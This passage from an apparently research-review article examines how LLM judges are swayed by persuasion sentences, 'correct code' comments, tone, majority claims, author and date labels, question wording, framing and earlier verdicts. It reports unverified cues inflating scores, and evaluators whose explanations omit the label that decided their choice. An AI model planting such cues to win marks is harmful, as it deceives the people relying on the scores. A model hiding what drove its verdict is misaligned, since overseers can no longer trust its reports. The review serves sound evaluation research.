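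The researchers count any rise, however small, as a success, and they didn't test a neutral sentence of similar length. Some of the successes may therefore come from noise or the extra text. Chance is unlikely to explain 23 rises in 24 cases, but it could easily produce 16.

Across the seven persuasion techniques that Hwang and colleagues tested, GPT-4o's scores fell by 0.7% overall, so their conclusion that all the evaluators are vulnerable to persuasion is incomplete for this model. Appeals to consistency and reciprocity each raised its scores by about 1.6% or 1.7%, but claims of majority support lowered them by an average of 4.5%. GPT-4o mini also gave lower average scores on every benchmark to solutions that included this claim.

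Some techniques mix persuasion with claims about the solution. The pity sentences include concessions that the solution "may not be flawless" or has "areas for growth", so they are partly unfavourable, and their poor results don't show that appeals to sympathy have no effect on evaluators. Several reciprocity sentences describe the reasoning as clear and well organised, and clarity was one of the criteria in the grading prompt. The consistency sentences refer to past high marks that were made up and that the evaluator can't check.

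Combining two techniques had a larger effect. With the smaller Qwen model, consistency and identity together raised scores by 7.8% on average, about twice the sum of their separate effects. Picking the best of 21 possible pairs exaggerates the effect somewhat, but even the tenth-best pair had a larger effect than the sum of its two techniques' separate effects.

Appeals also helped solutions win pairwise comparisons, though there is less evidence for this. The same Qwen model compared two solutions to each of 100 questions, in both orders. Adding a consistency appeal to one solution increased its wins from 36% to 42%. The other solution's wins barely changed, from 41% to 40.5%, so the appeal mostly turned ties into wins.

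### Comments that call code correct

Programs provide another test with a known answer, because comments don't change what code does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2026) collected 200 programming problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect human-written solution per problem. They removed the original comments and put a single new one at the top. Evaluators reasoned step by step before deciding whether the program was correct.

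The table shows how often GPT-4o accepted the programs, averaged over C++, Python, Java and JavaScript.

| Comment | Correct programs accepted | Incorrect programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 40% |
| "correct code" | 93% | 51% |
| Written by an expert | 88% | 42% |
| Written by a beginner | 81% | 34% |

Calling a program correct biased GPT-4o in its favour far more than calling its author an expert did. This is a problem because the comment has no source and the author of an incorrect program can easily add it. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the same pattern in these languages. It accepted about 10 percentage points more incorrect programs when they were labelled "correct code", and almost no more when they came with a claim of expertise.

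The "beginner" comment had a larger effect than the "expert" one, much as unfavourable cues did in the study by Xu and colleagues. GPT-4o's overall accuracy stayed between 73% and 74% when the comment was added. But the model rejected more programs, both correct and incorrect, so the comment made it stricter without making it better or worse at telling them apart. Measuring only overall accuracy would miss this change, which matters to an applicant whose correct program is rejected because of the word "beginner".

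### Cheerful tone and majority opinion

Emotional tone is harder to test with an unchanged answer, because the tone is part of the text. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers for which people had already chosen the better one. A language model then rewrote both answers, making the worse one emotional and removing emotion from the better one. For example, it described a false claim that 0.11 is greater than 0.9 as "wonderful and exciting". The researchers did the same with assertive language. To test the effect of majority opinion, they left both answers unchanged and added a statement that most people preferred the worse one.

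They measure the share of originally correct choices that became wrong. Unlike Ye and colleagues' robustness rate, this measure doesn't count repeated wrong choices in an evaluator's favour.

| Evaluator | Emotional tone | Assertive tone | Majority claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.5% | 5.9% | 19.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0% | 9.0% | 22.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.7% | 11.6% | 15.1% |
| o4-mini | 8.3% | 10.3% | 8.8% |
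| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.3% | 35.3% | 43.6% |
| Prometheus 7B | 51.4% | 68.4% | 25.2% |

Emotional tone had little effect on the stronger general-purpose models. But Prometheus, a small model trained specifically to evaluate text, lost half of its correct choices. Training a model to evaluate text doesn't guarantee that it will ignore tone.

Even the small percentages may overstate the effect of tone, because some choices would change if the researchers repeated the same test, and the measure excludes changes from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 384 changes from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right, a net loss of 2% of its 4,504 verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo made 1,087 changes from right to wrong and 118 from wrong to right, a net loss of 22%, which is much stronger evidence of a real bias.

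Majority claims swayed most of these evaluators, but a similar claim lowered GPT-4o's scores in the maths study. The placement may explain the difference. Zhou and colleagues put the claim in the instructions, where it looks like information from the person asking for the evaluation. In the maths study it was part of the solution, where an evaluator has less reason to trust it because it looks like an author's attempt to win marks. The studies also used different models, tasks and formats, so testing this explanation would require an experiment that moves the same sentence from one place to the other.

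### Labels for the author or source

A label can be favourable without praising the answer. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six evaluators 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled the two texts in each pair as, for example, "human" and "language model", then swapped the labels. They measured how much the swap changed the first text's win rate. If the first text wins 60% of the time when labelled "human" and 44% when labelled "language model", the shift is 16 percentage points in favour of "human".

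That was GPT-4o's actual shift for stories. Gemma 3 favoured the "human" label by 45 points. For factual answers, GPT-4o favoured "human" over "unknown" by 7 points and "expert" over "unknown" by 18. Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small effects that varied in direction and, with only 100 pairs, could well be noise.

The largest shifts came from education and date labels. Qwen3-235B favoured stories by "educated" authors over those by "uneducated" ones by 74 points, and Claude 3 Haiku favoured stories labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950 by 71. Preferring recent work is much easier to justify for factual answers than for stories, because a 1950 explanation may be out of date in ways the evaluator can't detect, whereas a story can be judged from its text. Yet the average shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points), perhaps because evaluators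 have no firm standard for which of two stories is better.

These evaluators are all fairly old. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models chose sets of 20 story ingredients from a list of 200 one-sentence descriptions of events, characters, settings and styles, then rated their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Because every set drew on the same prewritten sentences, a model couldn't recognise its own sets by their writing style.

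For each model, the researchers found 40 pairs of sets that it had rated almost equally without labels. Each pair contained one of the model's own sets and one of another model's. The researchers presented each set three times as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model".

| Who really chose the set | Labelled as its own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
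| The evaluator | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed scores by about 0.4 points, while the real source made almost no difference. All ten models gave higher average scores to sets labelled as their own. Compared with ratings without labels, "your own" raised scores on average and "another language model" lowered them.

Labels can therefore still affect newer and more capable models. The task probably made the effect larger than it would be for ordinary marking, because a list of story ingredients has no correct score and gives the evaluator little to assess. The wording of the label also matters. In Popov's tests with still newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave slightly lower marks on average to documents whose filenames named Claude as the author, the opposite of what the "your own" label would suggest. A model may not infer from the name Claude in a filename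 that the work is its own.

The studies above don't show how recent frontier models respond to attached praise. GPT-4.1 is among the most capable evaluators in the praise and persuasion studies, and favourable cues barely raised the scores it gave on average. But one cue could still have raised them more, as happened with Llama, so a tester using a newer model should try the revision note on it directly.

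### Whether explanations mention the label

To check whether an evaluator's explanations reveal these effects, Marioriyad and colleagues asked for a short reason with each choice and counted how often the reason mentioned the label.

| Labels and texts | Evaluator | Shift towards the first label | Explanations mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| New or old, stories | Claude 3 Haiku | 71 points | 0% |
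| Educated or uneducated, stories | Qwen3-235B | 74 points | 13% |
| New or old, factual answers | GPT-4o | 30 points | 0% |
| New or old, factual answers | Qwen3-235B | 32 points | 57% |
| Human or language model, stories | GPT-4o | 16 points | 0% |
| Black or white author, factual answers | Qwen3-235B | −3 points | 46% |

The date of a story decided most of Claude 3 Haiku's choices, but its explanations never mentioned the date. In the last row, nearly half of Qwen3-235B's explanations mentioned the author's ethnicity, but swapping the ethnicities hardly changed its choices. A model's explanations are therefore not evidence of whether a label influenced its choices.

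If a label decides 16 choices out of 100, an honest evaluator can reasonably leave it out of the other 84 explanations. It should not leave the label out of all 100, and doing so is indefensible when the label causes a shift of 71 points.

The prompt format may have contributed to the problem. It asked for the answer first and the reason second, so the model was justifying a choice it had already made. Models that reason before choosing might mention the labels more often, but a tester would still learn more from swapping the labels than from reading the reasons.

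### What changes inside the evaluator

Xu and colleagues looked for the effect of cues in the model's internal calculations instead. Llama-3.1-8B processes text through a series of 32 layers, each of which represents every token as a list of 4,096 numbers, called a hidden state or activation. The researchers used the hidden state of the last token before the score because the model has by then processed the whole answer and any attached note.

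1. **Measure the difference.** They ran the plain and the cued versions through the model and subtracted one hidden state from the other. With lists of only two numbers, a plain version at (4, 1) and a cued version at (5, 3) would give a difference of (1, 2).
2. **Estimate a direction.** They kept the pairs in which the cue had moved the score by at least two points in the expected direction, and looked for what their differences had in common. If most resembled (1, 2), the direction would be "one step along the first number and two along the second". They scaled each direction to a length of 1.
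3. **Add or subtract it.** While the model processed a plain answer, they added a multiple of the direction to the hidden state at one layer and let the remaining layers run normally. With cued answers, they subtracted it. In symbols, the new state is h + αv, where h is the original state, v is the direction and α sets the strength. They limited α so that at least 93% of the outputs were still valid scores and the answers stayed in roughly the same order.
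4. **Compare it with a random direction.** They repeated the additions with random directions of the same length, at the same layer and strength. If any sufficiently large disturbance changed the score, these would work as well.

Without any change to the text, adding the direction for majority disapproval to plain answers moved Llama's distribution of scores by 3.43 points, and adding the direction for the favourable revision note moved it by 0.85. Random directions moved it by an average of 0.31 in the first case and 0.14 in the second.

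Subtracting a direction partly undid the effect of three unfavourable cues (missing citations, majority disapproval and unreviewed output), removing 52% to 62% of the difference between the cued and plain score distributions. It still removed 45% to 54% when the researchers estimated the direction from one set of answers and tested it on others. They didn't report the subtraction test for favourable cues, so the evidence for those cues comes only from adding a direction.

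This is good evidence that the directions can cause scores to change, but it doesn't prove that a written cue normally works through them. Xu and colleagues make the same distinction, and say that a separate test would have to trace the path from the cue to the score.

Each direction might simply represent "give a lower score" or "give a higher score", because the researchers estimated it from pairs with large score changes. Comparing it with random directions is a weak test of this, because a random direction in a space with 4,096 dimensions almost certainly has little to do with scoring. In a better test, the researchers replaced the direction for one cue with the direction for another. For majority disapproval, the substitutes moved scores by 1.38 points on average, compared with 3.43 for the correct direction and 0.31 for random ones. The directions therefore seem to contain something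 specific to each cue as well as something they share.

The shared part could be a general tendency to score lower or the model's representation of a bad answer. Estimating a direction from answers with real mistakes would help distinguish these. If it closely matched the direction for majority disapproval, the model might be treating the note as evidence that the answer was wrong and misjudging how strong that evidence is. If the two directions were unrelated, the note would be lowering the score through a process that has little to do with the answer's quality.

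The hidden states also show that a model can register a cue without changing its score. A classifier reached 0.97 at distinguishing plain answers from unfavourably cued ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting which cued answers would lose at least a point was harder, and the best result on three benchmarks that the classifier hadn't trained on was 0.82. Traces of a favourable phrase inside an evaluator are therefore not enough to show bias, and a tester still has to compare the scores.

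## Positive and negative wording of the question

The wording of a question can favour one verdict even when the judged text and everything attached to it stay the same. A tester can check for this by asking about the same text twice, with opposite wording. An evaluator that answers "yes" to "Is this essay acceptable?" should answer "no" to "Is this essay unacceptable?" If it gives the same answer to both questions, the tester knows that one answer is wrong without needing to know whether the essay is acceptable.

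In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) put such pairs of questions to 14 evaluators. The evaluators judged whether answers were truthful, whether comments were toxic and whether sentences were grammatical, with 1,000 items for each task. They also judged whether 300 responses gave usable help with a prohibited goal. The table shows eight of the evaluators.

| Evaluator | Contradictory pairs | "Yes" to both minus "no" to both |
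|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5.7% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.8% | −2.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 7.0% | +4.4 points |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | −1.1 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.9% | +4.8 points |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 26.4% | −7.1 points |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 59.5% | −36.4 points |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 66.3% | +0.4 points |

The middle column is a gross flip rate, averaged over the four tasks. The last column is a net rate, which is twice the agreement score that Hwang and colleagues report. All four Llama models leaned towards "yes" and all four OpenAI models towards "no", while the Qwen models were mixed. A lean towards "yes" helps a text when the question asks about a merit and harms it when the question asks about a fault. A positively worded question therefore works against the text when the evaluator leans towards "no".

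The smallest Llama model gave contradictory answers on two-thirds of the pairs but had almost no net lean. The larger models leaned by only a few points.

Hwang and colleagues estimated run-to-run noise by asking GPT-5-mini the same questions three times, and its answers disagreed on 0.8% of items. Noise therefore explains little of its 5.7% contradiction rate. They didn't repeat this test for the other models or compare the negated question with a plain paraphrase, so some of the contradictions might have appeared after any rewording.

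Other contradictions may come from the wording of the questions. GPT-5 answered "yes" both when asked whether an outline for a violent video game "provided" concrete guidance and when asked whether it "avoided" it. One explanation cited the outline's specific design elements, and the other cited its lack of concrete steps. Both descriptions fit a response that is partly specific, though the two answers should still have given the same verdict. Negative questions can also be ambiguous in English. "No" in reply to "Is the answer not truthful?" can mean "No, it isn't truthful", in which case the recorded answer is contradictory even though the verdict hasn't changed.

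Requiring a model to answer every wording of a question correctly can make it look less reliable than it is. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models about legal, medical and financial cases in plain and negated forms, such as "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?" A case counts as correct only if the model answers every variant correctly, and some models with high average accuracy scored close to zero on this measure. But each case has about 63 yes/no variants, so a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 63 correctly in only about 4% of cases.

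### Separating the verdict from the answer

A contradictory pair of answers isn't enough to identify its cause. In the prompts that Hwang and colleagues used, "Yes" always came before "No", so the OpenAI models' lean towards "no" could be a bias against agreeing with what the question proposes, a bias against the word "yes" or a bias towards the option listed last.

*Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these causes by changing each one independently. Suppose an evaluator has to decide whether an essay should pass. The tester asks in one version whether it approves of passing the essay and in another whether it opposes passing it, and lists the two permitted answers in both orders for each version.

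| Question | Printed order | Answer that passes the essay | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do you approve of passing it? | Yes, no | Yes (first) | 50% |
| Do you oppose passing it? | Yes, no | No (second) | 80% |
| Do you approve of passing it? | No, yes | Yes (second) | 60% |
| Do you oppose passing it? | No, yes | No (first) | 70% |

1. **Stance.** The average pass rate is 65%. This estimates the evaluator's underlying opinion, because "yes" and the first position each favour passing in exactly half of the rows.
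2. **Flipped question.** With "yes" printed first, the essay passes 50% of the time when passing requires a "yes" and 80% when it requires a "no". The difference is −30 points, and an ordinary paired-question test would stop here. With "no" printed first, the difference is −10.
3. **Word.** The average of −30 and −10 is −20, which is the part that remains whatever the printed order.
4. **Position.** Half of the gap between −30 and −10 is −10, the effect of being printed first. The two parts add up to the original −30.

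The word effect still mixes an aversion to "yes" with a reluctance to agree. To separate them, the tester replaces the words with letters, so that A might stand for "I approve" and B for "I do not approve", and varies which letter has which meaning and which comes first. Suppose the essay now passes 75% of the time when the question asks about approving and 55% when it asks about opposing. The evaluator then has a 20-point preference for agreeing with whatever the question proposes, which Huang calls *verdict attachment*. If the effects add, the word "yes" must have lowered the pass rate by 40 points, and the preference for agreeing offset half of that.

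Huang applied the method to 20 moral dilemmas, using ten models at various levels of reasoning and about 1.35 million calls. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest flipped-question difference, −91 points. The word accounted for −70 points and the position for −21, with no clear verdict attachment. This estimate is based on fewer complete sets of answers than planned.

GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning appeared almost unbiased on the ordinary test, with a difference of −8 points that could be zero. Yet its verdict attachment was +42 points, the largest of any model, and the effect appeared again when Huang replaced the letters with numbers or symbols. On the ordinary test, an opposite effect of the word "yes" had presumably cancelled it out. An ordinary paired-question test would therefore have missed this model's preference for agreeing.

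Huang also gives a formula that accounts for why wording changes borderline verdicts more often than clear ones. The chance of a given verdict is

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

where θ is the model's stance on a scale from −1 to 1, m is the push from the wording, s is how gradually the verdict changes as the stance changes, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns the result into a probability. Huang estimates θ from numerical ratings, which varied much less with wording than the yes/no answers did. If m and s are both 0.2, a model with no preference (θ = 0) gives the verdict 73% of the time under one wording and 27% under the other. With a strong preference (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 95%. The wording pushes equally hard in both cases, but the gap shrinks from 46 points to 4.

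These results come from moral choices rather than from marking texts. Huang also assumes that approving and opposing are opposites, although someone undecided might do neither. The method is still easy to apply to an evaluator that accepts or rejects texts.

### Describing options as gains or losses

Gain and loss framing, as in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, changes the description of the options instead of negating the question. Studies of language models differ on how much this framing matters, partly because they compare different things.

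In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) report one of the largest effects. They asked 82 models to imagine that every living person had to choose A or B. People who choose A always survive, and people who choose B die unless enough others choose it too. When the prompt's description of the outcomes began by guaranteeing survival to anyone who chose A, the models chose B in 4.3% of trials. When it said instead that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, the models chose B in 68.8% of trials, a change of 64.5 percentage points.

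Each version leaves something for the reader to infer, although Wang and Zhang describe them as logically equivalent. The first leaves out that people who choose B survive if most others do too. The second leaves out that people who choose A are safe when A wins, and it doesn't cover an exact tie. The best choice also depends on what other people choose. If everyone reads the same prompt, wording that makes B attractive is a reason to expect others to choose B, which makes B less dangerous, so changing one's choice could be reasonable. An evaluator marking an essay doesn't have this reason to change its mark, because the quality of the essay doesn't depend on how other evaluators will mark it.

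*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* uses more closely matched descriptions of a safe option and a gamble. With no further information, the models chose the safe option 27 to 79 points less often under loss wording than under gain wording. When they could read four cards about the options, this gap fell from 62 points to 4 for GPT-4.1 but rose from 60 to 66 for GPT-4o-mini. Most of the details on the cards were arguments against the gamble, which models mainly chose under loss wording, so the cards may have reduced the gap without making the models less sensitive to framing. Paraphrasing the scenarios without changing the frame also made the gap without cards vary by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

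Even these descriptions may not be fully equivalent. Most of GPT-4.1's remaining gap came from the statement that 400 people "will die for certain". The matching statement, that 200 of 600 "are saved for certain", doesn't specify what happens to the other 400.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) tested 20 models and found that conversational models were highly sensitive to gain and loss framing, whereas models trained for mathematical reasoning were largely insensitive. This result is less reassuring than it seems because the two frames describe different outcomes. In one example, the gain version offers a choice between an 80% chance of winning 5,000 and a certain gain of 3,500, while the loss version offers a choice between an 80% chance of losing 5,000 and a certain loss of 3,500.

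A model counts as consistent on this measure only if it switches options between the version about winning and the version about losing. The gamble is worth 4,000 on average, more than the certain amount, so it is the better option when winning and the worse one when losing. A cautious model that took the certain amount both times would count as inconsistent, though caution is a coherent preference. The result is therefore good evidence that reasoning models calculate average payoffs reliably, but much weaker evidence that they respond identically to two descriptions of the same outcome.

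In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 scenarios about medical, financial, legal and career decisions. They worded each in two ways, giving either the chance of success (such as 60%) or the matching chance of not succeeding (40%). Seven models advised "yes", "no" or "uncertain". Their advice changed with the wording in 32.4% of cases, and the rate was about 33% for both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models.

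Only 0.6% of cases switched directly between "yes" and "no". In at least 92% of the changes, loss wording made the advice less favourable, by turning "uncertain" into "no" or "yes" into "uncertain". In a smaller test with three models and more conversational prompts, gain and loss wording produced different answers in 34.3% of comparisons, compared with 7.1% for repeats of the same prompt. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate in that test was only 14%, so a model's sensitivity to wording may not be even roughly the same from one set of prompts to another.

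### When reasoning helps

Reasoning probably helps most when a calculation settles the answer, as in Ge and colleagues' gambles if the aim is to maximise the average payoff. In the advice scenarios, no calculation can determine whether a 60% chance of success is good enough, because the prompt doesn't specify how much risk the person will accept. The "uncertain" option also means that a small change in attitude can change the answer.

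Other results suggest that reasoning reduces these effects without reliably removing them. In Wang and Zhang's exploratory comparison, the change between versions was about 76 points for responses without visible reasoning and 25 for responses with it, although the two groups may have differed in other ways. Huang compared reasoning settings of the same models. Reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's flipped-question difference about 70 points closer to zero. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the highest setting nearly eliminated the effect of position but left the effect of the word in place. The setting also doesn't reliably show how much a model reasons, since at low effort Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning on 96.5% of calls.

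Framing can also shift the probabilities a model assigns to its options while barely changing its choices. In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), a decision model called Jev chose a guaranteed outcome over a gamble in all 500 gain-worded trials and 485 of 500 loss-worded ones. But loss wording raised the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by an average of 34 percentage points. In an edited version of the scenario, loss wording lowered that probability by 11 points.

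### Scoring investments and essays

Framing also affects assessments of financial information. Researchers sent 900 prompts to each of nine OpenAI models for *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026), a report from CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. The prompts covered ten invented scenarios and presented the same information positively or negatively. In one pair, a firm had either 77% client retention or 23% client churn (the share who leave), according to EconoTimes's *CFA Study Finds Prompt Framing Alters Some AI Investment Scores* (2026).

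Each of these figures can be calculated from the other, so they don't justify different assessments. Yet client retention was one of the two scenarios with the strongest and most consistent framing effects. The other was drawdown, the fall in an investment's value from its peak. CFA Institute's summary doesn't give the size of the shifts, so it isn't clear how often they would change an investment decision.

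In *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific*, Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues tested broader changes to the prompt than positive or negative wording. They had three models mark 153 psychology essays from three UK universities under 27 prompts each. The prompts varied in the detail of the marking criteria, the information about the usual spread of marks, and the instructions for arriving at a mark.

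The level of detail in the criteria explained 57% of the variation in accuracy between prompts for Gemini 3 Flash, but had no significant effect for GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6. For those two models, the method of arriving at a mark explained 35% and 32% of the variation, respectively, and information about the usual marks explained a further 24% for Claude. These figures are rough because there were only 27 prompts per model, and the plausible range for Gemini's 57% is 29% to 78%. A prompt that works well with one model still needs testing again on another.

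The practical effect of the prompt is harder to determine. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt used Gemini and had a typical error of 5.8 marks out of 100, while the worst used Claude and had an error of 10.9. Giving every essay the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0. The gap between best and worst reflects the choice of model as well as the prompt. It is also exaggerated, as Corsi and colleagues acknowledge, because they picked the two combinations after seeing the results for the same essays.

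A full set of marking criteria and a statement that about 25% of students receive the top grade both give an evaluator information it should use. Comparing prompts with and without that information therefore isn't evidence about neutral rephrasing either.

### A rephrased question or a stricter standard

A tester needs to check whether the two questions set the same standard before calling a change of verdict inconsistent. It helps to list the conditions the text could be in and write down the correct answer to both questions for each one.

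| Condition of the paper | Is it acceptable? | Is it unacceptable? | Is it free of faults? | Is it seriously flawed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| One small fault | Yes | No | No | No |
| A fatal fault | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The first two questions have opposite answers in every row, so they form a fair pair. For a paper with one small fault, "no" is the correct answer to both of the last two, even though they sound like opposites. A tester who paired them would count those correct answers as a contradiction. Hwang and colleagues' introductory example, "Does this seem fine?" and "Does this seem problematic?", has a similar weakness, since a mostly sound text can have a problem.

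Instructions can also change the standard by changing the verdict in cases of doubt. "Accept the paper unless you find a clear error" and "Reject the paper unless the evidence convinces you" lead to the same verdict on papers that are obviously good or bad, but to different verdicts on a paper that the evaluator can't fully check. Similarly, Xu and colleagues' instruction to mark strictly should lower scores, and an evaluator that ignored it would be at fault.

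The safest way to test the wording alone is to state the same standard in both prompts. For example, both could say that a paper is acceptable if it has no fatal fault and that an uncheckable claim counts as a small fault. One prompt then asks whether the paper is acceptable, and the other asks whether it is unacceptable. If the verdicts differ more between these prompts than they do across repeats and plain paraphrases of the same prompt, the tester can no longer attribute the difference to a change of standard.

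## Favourable or unfavourable words earlier in the conversation

Suppose a model gives the same essay a higher score, in answer to the same question, because an earlier message about a holiday contained "excellent" and "trustworthy". This would be priming in the strict sense, since those words carry no information about the essay. The evidence that it happens is indirect. Irrelevant words affect what models write, and earlier verdicts and scores affect later ones, but neither finding shows that favourable words about one subject raise the score of a text about another.

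### Priming as a change in probability

Psychologists detect word priming in people by timing their responses. A language model does about the same amount of computation for every token, so its speed reveals nothing comparable. Researchers instead check whether a target word becomes more probable after a related word (the prime) than after an unrelated one:

log P(target | related prime) − log P(target | unrelated prime) > 0

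If "butter" has a probability of 8% after "bread" and 2% after "doctor", the difference is ln(0.08/0.02), or about 1.4.

Colombi and Strapparava, in *Semantic Priming in GPT*, compared the probabilities GPT-4o mini gave to 250 target words after related and unrelated primes. In one prompt, either "below" (related) or "postage" (unrelated) came before a sentence about a Ferrari finishing six places "…" a Mercedes, where the target was "above". Related primes made the target more probable in the 127 pairs with complete data. However, 40% of the probabilities were missing, and when the researchers filled the gaps with statistical estimates, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.088). The software returned only the most likely candidates, so the missing targets were probably the improbable ones, and neither analysis handles that kind of gap well.

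An earlier experiment gave a clearer result. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?*, Cai, Duan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT read sentences and then give a word it associated with each ambiguous word, such as "post". After a sentence about a man accepting a post at a firm, 53% of its answers fitted the primed meaning (a job rather than mail), compared with 33% without such a sentence. When the sentence said "job" instead of "post", the figure was 38%, not significantly higher than 33%, so reading the word itself mattered much more than reading about the same idea.

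Priming can also disappear when the sentence leaves little doubt about the answer. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) describes a test of BERT, an early model that fills gaps in text. A related prime helped BERT find the missing word only when the sentence left many possibilities open. When the sentence already pointed to one word, the prime made the correct word less probable. A model evaluating a whole essay may be closer to the second case.

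### Irrelevant words that leak into the output

GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". Gonen, Blevins and colleagues call this *semantic leakage*, an undue influence of a word's meaning on later output, in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024). They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control that left out the irrelevant idea, such as "He works as a".

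Their measure, the leak rate, is the share of pairs in which the output after the full prompt is closer in meaning to the irrelevant idea than the control output is. Ties count as half, so a model without leakage should score about 50%. All 13 models scored higher, from 61% to 86% depending on the model and how the researchers measured closeness. GPT-4o's rate was 77% on one measure of closeness. If the outputs that didn't leak split evenly, about 54% did leak, since 54% plus half of the remaining 46% is 77%. The rate doesn't measure how strong the influence was in each case.

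Some of this leakage may come from a sensible reading of odd prompts. Writers seldom put two unrelated sentences together, so a reader might expect the mention of yellow to matter. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested part of this explanation by attributing the irrelevant idea to someone other than the person in the question. Leakage barely changed, and every model still scored above 50%.

A theme from earlier in a conversation can also influence a model's output after the subject changes. In *IMPLICITMEMBENCH*, Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models either an evocative paragraph, on a theme such as an Arctic expedition, or a dry technical one. After two neutral exchanges, the models had to invent names, taglines or concepts. A separate model rated how much the evocative theme had influenced the results, and the averages ranged from 43 to 52 out of 100.

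These tasks have many acceptable answers, and they measure the influence of subject matter. Scoring an essay allows fewer defensible answers and depends on evidence in the prompt. Leakage makes it plausible that "excellent" in an earlier message could make a high mark slightly more likely, but this is a prediction about evaluators, not a finding.

### Few direct tests of ratings

In human studies of affective priming, people judge something neutral after seeing something pleasant or unpleasant. The equivalent for a language model evaluator would be to put irrelevant favourable, unfavourable or neutral words before the same text and compare the scores. No published experiment appears to do this, so the strong claim that favourable words prime better evaluations rests on indirect evidence.

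The closest test, in Hämäläinen's *On Psychology of AI* (2025), varied the order of favourable and unfavourable words. It adapted a 1946 experiment in which a description lists a person's good and bad qualities. The two candidates in each of 200 pairs had the same adjectives, but one list began with the positive ones and the other with the negative ones. If early favourable words improve how a model interprets the rest of the description, the candidate with the positive adjectives first should do better.

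When both candidates appeared in one prompt, ChatGPT chose the candidate whose positive qualities came first, Gemini chose each equally often, and Claude refused to choose. When the models rated the candidates separately, ChatGPT and Claude usually gave both the same rating, but otherwise they tended to favour the candidate whose negative qualities came first. Gemini favoured that candidate most often. Separate ratings are more relevant to an evaluator that marks one text at a time, and in those ratings the early favourable words did not seem to help.

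Other studies add irrelevant text without making it favourable. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) gave evaluators irrelevant information alongside requests to classify as safe or unsafe, and most evaluators' accuracy hardly changed. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks* (2026), evaluators rated the similarity of two documents that differed by a small edit. Surrounding the edit with text on an unrelated topic raised the similarity scores. This shows that irrelevant text can change a rating, but the experiment varied the text's topic, not how positive it was.

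*The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity in Shaping Large Language Model* (2026) reports that positive emotional prompts made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with or please the user. A more sycophantic evaluator might well give higher marks, but the experiment didn't include any marking.

### Earlier verdicts

There is much more evidence on the effect of earlier judgements. Running many items through one conversation is cheaper than starting a new one each time, so an evaluator may have just rejected ten pieces of code when it gets to the eleventh. In *AMEL* (accumulated message effects on LLM judgments), Temkit (2026) tested how such a history affects yes/no verdicts, using 12 models and 84,088 calls.

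The models judged whether code was ready for use, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy, with 21 items of each kind. Each model judged every item ten times on its own and ten times after each of several constructed histories. Each history contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 judgements of other items from the same field, with 90% "no" verdicts, 90% "yes" verdicts or an even split. The earlier verdicts were all correct, so a history with mostly "no" verdicts also contained mostly bad code, offensive comments or unhealthy meals.

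Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points and concludes that a conversation pulls verdicts towards whichever answer has prevailed in it. The size is hard to interpret and the direction is probably wrong, because the conclusion conflicts with the paper's own definition of its bias score:

bias score = P(r\* | history) − P(r\* | no history)

Here r\* is "yes" after a mostly "yes" history, and "no" after a mostly "no" or balanced one. A positive score after a one-sided history therefore means that the model moved towards the more common answer in that history. But the score after mostly "no" histories is negative, so the models said "no" less often than they did without a history. The table shows all three averages as changes in "yes" verdicts.

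| Earlier verdicts | Reported bias score | Change in "yes" verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Balanced | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

Three other results in the paper support this reading:

- GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" a probability of only 13% on code without a history, and both one-sided histories raised it.
- On the same code, the average score for Nano and Llama 3.2 3B after mostly "no" histories was −0.32 or lower. The probability of "yes" can't fall by 32 points from 13% or 14%, but the probability of "no" can.
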